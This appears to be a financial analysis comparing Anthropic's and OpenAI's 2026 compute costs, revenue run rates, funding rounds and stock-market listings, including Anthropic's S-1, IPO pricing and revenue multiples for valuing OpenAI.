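Serving customers is a fairly small part of Anthropic's computing bill. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on it and $9.7 billion on computing for research, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The $2.4 billion was only 15% of Anthropic's revenue, whereas OpenAI's cost of revenue was 57% of its revenue in 2025. This comparison makes Anthropic's costs look lower relative to OpenAI's than they are, because Anthropic records its cloud partners' share of revenue under sales and marketing, while OpenAI's figure probably includes Microsoft's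 share. OpenAI also serves hundreds of millions of free users.

Kahn also reported that Anthropic says it makes more than $2 of revenue for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. The half-year figures work out to only about $1.35. Anthropic may have been describing a more recent period or defining the cost more narrowly.

### Growth against fixed commitments

The argument for accepting large losses is that training a model costs the same whether a thousand customers use it or a hundred million, so if each customer brings in more than they cost to serve, enough growth will cover the cost of training. Garfinkle described OpenAI as spending wildly to win the game it created, and said the main uncertainty was whether the strategy would work.

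Anthropic is the best evidence that an AI company's losses can shrink relative to its revenue as it grows. In 2025 it had an operating loss of $1.76 for every dollar of revenue, worse than OpenAI's $1.60. By the third quarter of 2026, after its revenue had grown many times over, the loss was about three cents per dollar.

OpenAI's growth hasn't had the same effect, because its costs have grown almost as fast. Its third-quarter revenue was 3.1 times its 2025 quarterly average, and its costs were 2.8 times their 2025 average. If its gross margin and other costs had stayed at 2025 levels, OpenAI would have broken even at about $62 billion of annual revenue. But its total costs in the third quarter were equivalent to $94 billion a year. More revenue will make OpenAI profitable only if its spending on future models grows much more slowly than its sales, which is hard to achieve while competitors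 keep releasing better models.

However, Kahn pointed out that Anthropic has contracted to buy computing capacity years in advance, while many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic said in its filing that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and warned that it might have to lower its prices.

By November, Anthropic's commitments had reached $895.4 billion. Of that, $70 billion was due within twelve months, almost as much as the company's annualized revenue of about $71 billion at the end of September. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic's customers had committed to far less, with about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come as of June. The company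 has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend.

Some of the commitments are flexible, but Reuters reported that Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of the $518 billion it had committed to six partners in the September draft, or had to pay it regardless of use. Anthropic wrote of its Google contract, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." It could, however, cancel most of its agreements with Elon Musk's xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion. A company with more computers than it needs can use them for research or try to rent them out, although a slump in demand for AI would probably leave other companies with spare computers too.

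OpenAI faces the same mismatch, since many of its customers can also leave at short notice. A sudden collapse in revenue is less likely at OpenAI than at Anthropic, because OpenAI's revenue comes from more than 100 million paying users, whereas two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's in 2025. But nobody has reported how much of its $856 billion plan OpenAI could cancel or postpone.

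After two flat months, OpenAI's annualized revenue was still more than double the level of a year earlier, so Landymore's December argument that it could no longer point to growth to justify its losses is too strong. But the 2027 forecast leaves little room for a longer stall. It puts revenue at $105 billion and cash burn at $40 billion, which implies spending of about $145 billion. If revenue stayed at $50 billion in 2027 and OpenAI didn't cut its spending, it would burn about $95 billion, which is most or all of the cash it is likely to have at the start of that year. OpenAI would surely cut something before then, and serving fewer customers would save some money. How much more it could save depends on the terms of its computing contracts.

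## Preparing to list on the stock market

OpenAI sent a draft IPO filing to the SEC by early June 2026, but in September it ruled out listing that year. Anthropic submitted its draft on June 1, and its shares began trading on November 19 after being priced at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. In early December OpenAI was aiming to list in 2027 and was having trouble filling a private funding round at a $1.25 trillion valuation.

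### What a company does before it lists

A company as large as OpenAI or Anthropic first needs three years of audited income statements for its S-1, the registration document it files with the SEC. It also needs internal controls, checks that keep wrong numbers out of the accounts. For example, one employee might record a sale and another compare it with the contract. After listing, the chief executive and the finance chief have to certify the results every quarter, so the finance staff must be able to finish each quarter's accounts quickly and correctly.

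The company also hires investment banks as underwriters. The banks check the company's claims, find investors, and usually buy the shares at a small discount to resell. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led Anthropic's offering, and 20 other banks took part, according to Anthropic (2026).

The company can then submit its draft S-1 confidentially. SEC staff read it and send questions, usually within about a month, and the company revises the draft until the staff have no more questions. The company must publish the S-1 and all its earlier drafts at least 15 days before the roadshow, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), an analysis from an investment research service. If OpenAI goes ahead, anyone will be able to compare its June draft with the final version.

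During the roadshow, executives present the company to large investors, and the banks collect orders within a published price range. The company sets the final price just before trading starts.

Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, so its roadshow could start on November 10 at the earliest. It priced the shares on November 18, and they began trading the next day, less than six months after it submitted the confidential draft.

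### The rules on publishing a run rate

A private company doesn't have to explain its run rate to the public, although fraud law covers what it tells investors when it raises money. The standard is higher for an S-1, where investors who lose money because of a materially false statement can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them.

SEC guidance from 2020 covers business measures, such as annualized revenue, that companies publish alongside their accounts. A company should define the measure, explain how it calculates it, and say why it is useful to investors and how managers use it. If the company changes the method, it should consider disclosing the change, the reasons for it and its effect. The rules for adjusted profit are stricter. The company has to give the nearest official figure at least as much prominence and show how to get from one to the other.

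If OpenAI put its run rates in an S-1, it would have to reveal the formula it declined to explain to Fortune. It would probably also have to explain why the mid-August figure of more than $40 billion included Azure revenue that OpenAI no longer received.

OpenAI could leave the run rate out of its S-1. But the filing must describe known trends that are likely to affect revenue, so OpenAI couldn't hide a long stall in revenue growth by omitting the figure.

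### OpenAI's valuation in March 2026

OpenAI was still raising money when the $25 billion figure leaked. It closed the funding round on March 31, raising $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank led the round, and more than $3 billion came from individual investors, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI raises $122 billion, touts $2 billion in revenue a month* (2026). Amazon and Nvidia also supply OpenAI with computing power, so part of their money will return to them as sales.

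The $852 billion valuation at which investors bought in March was 34 times OpenAI's annualized revenue and 65 times its recognized revenue for 2025. Reuters had described a listing at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, which would have been as much as 40 times annualized revenue and 17% above the March valuation.

### How the listing moved to 2027

On May 20, The Information reported that OpenAI was preparing to file within weeks, which could have put it on course to list before Anthropic. A day later, the publication reported that Altman had told staff the company might file and then delay the listing. There were also reports in May that Friar doubted whether OpenAI was ready to go public.

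OpenAI announced its confidential filing on June 8 in a short statement, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026). "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company wrote. It hadn't decided on timing and warned that "it may be a while", because some things it wanted to do, which it didn't specify, were "likely easier as a private company". The statement contained no revenue figure or valuation. OpenAI made it under a rule that lets a company announce a planned offering without the announcement counting as an offer to sell shares.

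On June 25 the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards a 2027 IPO, and Bloomberg published a similar story the next day. Shares in SoftBank, which expected to hold about $65 billion in OpenAI by October, fell by as much as 13%, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*. OpenAI had not yet held pre-IPO meetings with investors.

Friar told staff in August that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if it kept growing fast, according to two unnamed people who spoke to CNBC. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) summarizes their account. Friar called the IPO "a milestone, another fundraise" and told staff not to worry if Anthropic listed first.

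On September 11, Fortune's editor-in-chief asked Altman whether OpenAI would list in 2026 or 2027, and he said, "I would say not 2026." This was the first on-the-record confirmation that the listing would not come in 2026, according to Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*. The Financial Times reported that by December OpenAI planned to list in the first half of 2027.

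### Why OpenAI waited

Altman publicly cited safety as the reason. He told Fortune that it was "an ill-advised moment to go public" and that OpenAI had work to do on safety and on cooperation between the industry and governments. Earlier that week, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the dangers of AI, which set off calls to slow its development.

Safety can't be the original reason for the delay, at least not in the form Altman gave. Newspapers had reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027 eleven weeks before the interview, and Friar had told staff about it in August. Anthropic's chief executive was also calling for a slower release of new capabilities in September, yet Anthropic listed two months later. Safety may still have contributed to the delay. A company without public shareholders can hold back a profitable model more easily, and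 that would fit OpenAI's vague June statement. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether it was easier to talk about apocalyptic fears than about present concerns.

Valuation better explains the June delay. According to a report that Dina summarized, Altman had rejected an earlier listing at a lower price and was holding out for $1 trillion. This account is secondhand but plausible, because at the March multiple of 34, OpenAI's run rate of about $29 billion at the end of June would have implied a valuation of about $1 trillion. If the best price on offer was lower, investors were no longer willing to pay that multiple after a slow spring in which Anthropic overtook OpenAI.

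However, OpenAI was asking private investors for a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion in September, so a $1 trillion target doesn't explain why it stayed private in the autumn. A high valuation is much easier to get in a private round, because a company only has to find a few investors who agree with the price. OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion, whereas Anthropic sold more than $90 billion of shares in its IPO.

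Market conditions were fairly good when OpenAI decided to wait. Elon Musk's SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June at $135 a share, and its stock was at about $148 in early September, according to AllMind's figures. CNBC reported that SpaceX's uneven trading in between was one of the things worrying OpenAI's investors. AI stocks fell sharply in the autumn, after Altman had ruled out listing in 2026, but Anthropic still listed during the decline.

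There is less evidence that OpenAI's finances or controls weren't ready. Auditors had signed off on its 2025 accounts, and nobody has reported that they or the SEC found a problem. But Friar's reported doubts in May are hard to dismiss, since getting the company ready was her job. OpenAI had also lost several executives, and it left the $70 billion run rate uncorrected for nine days. That suggests it may not have been used to the discipline of public reporting, since a listed company would have come under heavy pressure to correct such a figure.

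Friar also said the $122 billion raised in March gave OpenAI flexibility, which explains how it could wait to list but not why it wanted to. Anthropic didn't urgently need cash either, since it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand when it filed, according to Mowshowitz. Besides raising cash, a listing opens a company to the widest range of investors and lets employees and early backers sell their shares more easily, as Fortune (2026) noted in June.

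OpenAI most likely waited to list because it had enough cash to do so and expected a better price after a few more quarters of growth. Waiting looked sensible at the end of September, when its run rate had just grown by 70% in three months, but less so by December, after two flat months.

### The autumn funding round

OpenAI set out in September to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By the end of October it had cut the target to about $20 billion because some investors had reduced their commitments during the sell-off, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). It also lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, which was still 47% higher than in March.

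At the start of December, OpenAI had secured about $11 billion and had given investors more time to commit, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), another summary of the Financial Times' reporting. One financial adviser said that none of their wealthy clients had expressed interest and that existing investors had needed "lots of arm twisting".

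The confusion over OpenAI's run rate can't have helped. At $70 billion of annualized revenue, a $1.4 trillion valuation was 20 times revenue, about the same multiple that Anthropic's investors had paid in May. At the correct $50 billion, it was 28 times. An investor who had relied on the higher figure found in October that the shares were 40% more expensive, relative to revenue, than they had seemed. Nobody has reported that a particular investor dropped out for this reason, but *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that investors complained that OpenAI's finances were opaque.

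Anthropic's listing gave investors an alternative to OpenAI's private round. They can now buy Anthropic's shares, read its accounts and sell whenever the market is open. Investors in OpenAI's private round get less information and may have to wait until after its IPO to sell. Landymore reported that an investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the "biggest loser" from the listing.

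Landymore's headline exaggerates, though. The missing $9 billion would cover only about two months of OpenAI's cash burn in the second half of 2026, and the company already had more than $100 billion. The weak demand matters more as a sign of the price OpenAI could get in an IPO.

OpenAI's results also affect the market it wants to list in. When the Wall Street Journal reported the flat run rate, AI stocks fell. Nvidia lost 8% that day and CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, lost 12%. But Forlini noted that troubles at Nvidia also contributed.

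### What Anthropic's S-1 added to the leaks

Leaks had already given investors a good idea of Anthropic's revenue. In June, Fortune carried a Bloomberg report that the company expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion. It was actually $11.56 billion, 6% higher. The draft prospectus that leaked in September also covered 2025, when operating expenses were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*).

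Anthropic's public S-1 showed an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, down from $2.1 billion a year earlier, and $3.9 billion in cash from operations, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Its adjusted operating margin rose from minus 13% in the first quarter to plus 19% in the second. These figures rule out losses as large as the company's sales, which its May run rate of $47 billion could not do because it measured only revenue.

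Anthropic also disclosed that an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. For the first half of the year, that would be roughly $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion, almost as much as its cloud partners' estimated share of sales. Anthropic presumably lost much of this revenue when it caught the customers, but it had already included the revenue in its run rate.

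Outside estimates of profitability turned out to be poor. PitchBook (2026) had inferred from data on computing that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44% in the second quarter. But in the first half, serving customers used only 15% of revenue and another 8% went to the cloud partners, which left about 77% before any other costs of delivering the service. Those other costs would have to be about 33% of revenue, more than the first two combined, to bring the margin down to 44%.

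According to the filing, Anthropic's seven founders together hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder decisions. Anthropic says a separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of the board. Ordinary investors get one vote per share but have little influence.

The first public version of Anthropic's filing had no third-quarter results. Some people accused the company of hiding them, but Mowshowitz thought it wasn't equipped to prepare full statements in the 26 days since the quarter ended. A later filing included the results, so investors learned that growth had slowed sharply before Anthropic set its share price.

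### How the shares were priced and traded

Anthropic first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Demand was strong enough for it to sell 980 million at $83, as Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reported. The underwriters then used their option to buy another 147 million. The offering raised these amounts:

| Part of the offering | Shares | Amount at $83 |
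| --- | --- | --- |
| Main offering | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
| Underwriters' extra shares | 147 million | $12.2 billion |
| Private sale to seven technology companies | 313 million | $26.0 billion |
| Total | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion |

About $2 billion of the total went to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares, and Anthropic received the rest, before fees. The seven technology companies were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Most of them make chips or rent out computers, so they stand to gain from Anthropic's spending. Their purchases are therefore weaker evidence that the price was right than purchases by ordinary funds.

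The $1.5 trillion valuation is fully diluted, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). That means it includes shares that haven't been issued yet but that employees and others have a right to receive. At $83 a share, the valuation implies about 18 billion shares, so the public offering covered about 6% of the company.

Anthropic priced its shares above its planned range but below what people had expected in September. Bettors on the prediction market Polymarket that month put the chance of a first-day value of $2 trillion or more at about 60%, AllMind reported.

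Anthropic's stock closed its first day up 17%, according to the Associated Press, but fell below $83 within a week, Fortune reported. On December 4 it was at about $120, 45% above the offer price. That made the company worth about $2.2 trillion on a fully diluted basis, almost $700 billion more than at the offer price. The increase is not far short of OpenAI's entire valuation in March. Anthropic didn't publish any new revenue figures in those two weeks that could explain the swing.

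### Valuing OpenAI on revenue

The table divides each company's valuation by three measures of revenue: the latest run rate, recognized revenue for the twelve months to the end of the latest quarter, and recognized revenue for 2025. OpenAI's twelve-month figures of about $17 billion and $27 billion are partly estimates.

| Valuation | Run rate | Previous twelve months | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
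| OpenAI, March 2026: $852 billion | 34 times | about 50 times | 65 times |
| Anthropic, May 2026: $965 billion | 21 times | 108 times | 210 times |
| Anthropic, IPO price: $1.5 trillion | 19 times | 42 times | 327 times |
| Anthropic, December 4: about $2.2 trillion | 27 times | 62 times | 474 times |
| OpenAI, private round in December: $1.25 trillion | 25 times | about 46 times | 96 times |

In the spring, Anthropic's valuation was much lower than OpenAI's as a multiple of run rate, but much higher as a multiple of recognized revenue. Anthropic's revenue was growing so fast that older figures were almost useless for valuing it, so run rate is the better measure as long as recent sales last.

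At the multiple of Anthropic's IPO price, OpenAI's $50 billion run rate would make it worth about $930 billion. At the multiple of December 4, it would be worth about $1.34 trillion. The $1.25 trillion that OpenAI was asking for falls between the two, so it was not outlandish on revenue alone. (Counting Anthropic's cloud sales net would raise these estimates by about 8%.)

But investors have good reasons to pay less for a dollar of OpenAI's revenue than for a dollar of Anthropic's. Anthropic's sales were growing again in October while OpenAI's were flat, and Anthropic's operating loss was far smaller.

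Gross margin also makes a large difference. At the IPO price, investors paid about 24 times Anthropic's annualized gross profit, if its margin was 77%. OpenAI's margin was 43% in 2025. If that still holds, its $50 billion of revenue leaves $21.5 billion of gross profit, and the same multiple would value the company at a little over $500 billion. OpenAI's margin has probably improved since then, and at 60% the valuation would be about $720 billion. These figures are rough because the two companies may include different costs in cost of revenue. Before Anthropic's S-1 came out, PitchBook expected investors to use Anthropic's gross margin as the benchmark for pricing OpenAI's offering, and OpenAI compares poorly on that measure.

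OpenAI could argue that current revenue understates the value of its hundreds of millions of free users, since it has only just started to show them ads. Investors may accept this, but they will first want to see how much it costs to serve those users.

Investors may wait a while for those figures. If OpenAI lists after mid-February 2027, it will need audited accounts for all of 2026, including the flat autumn. Anthropic's shares started trading 24 days after it published its S-1. If OpenAI took the same time and listed at the end of June 2027, the public would first see its accounts in early June, a year after the confidential filing.
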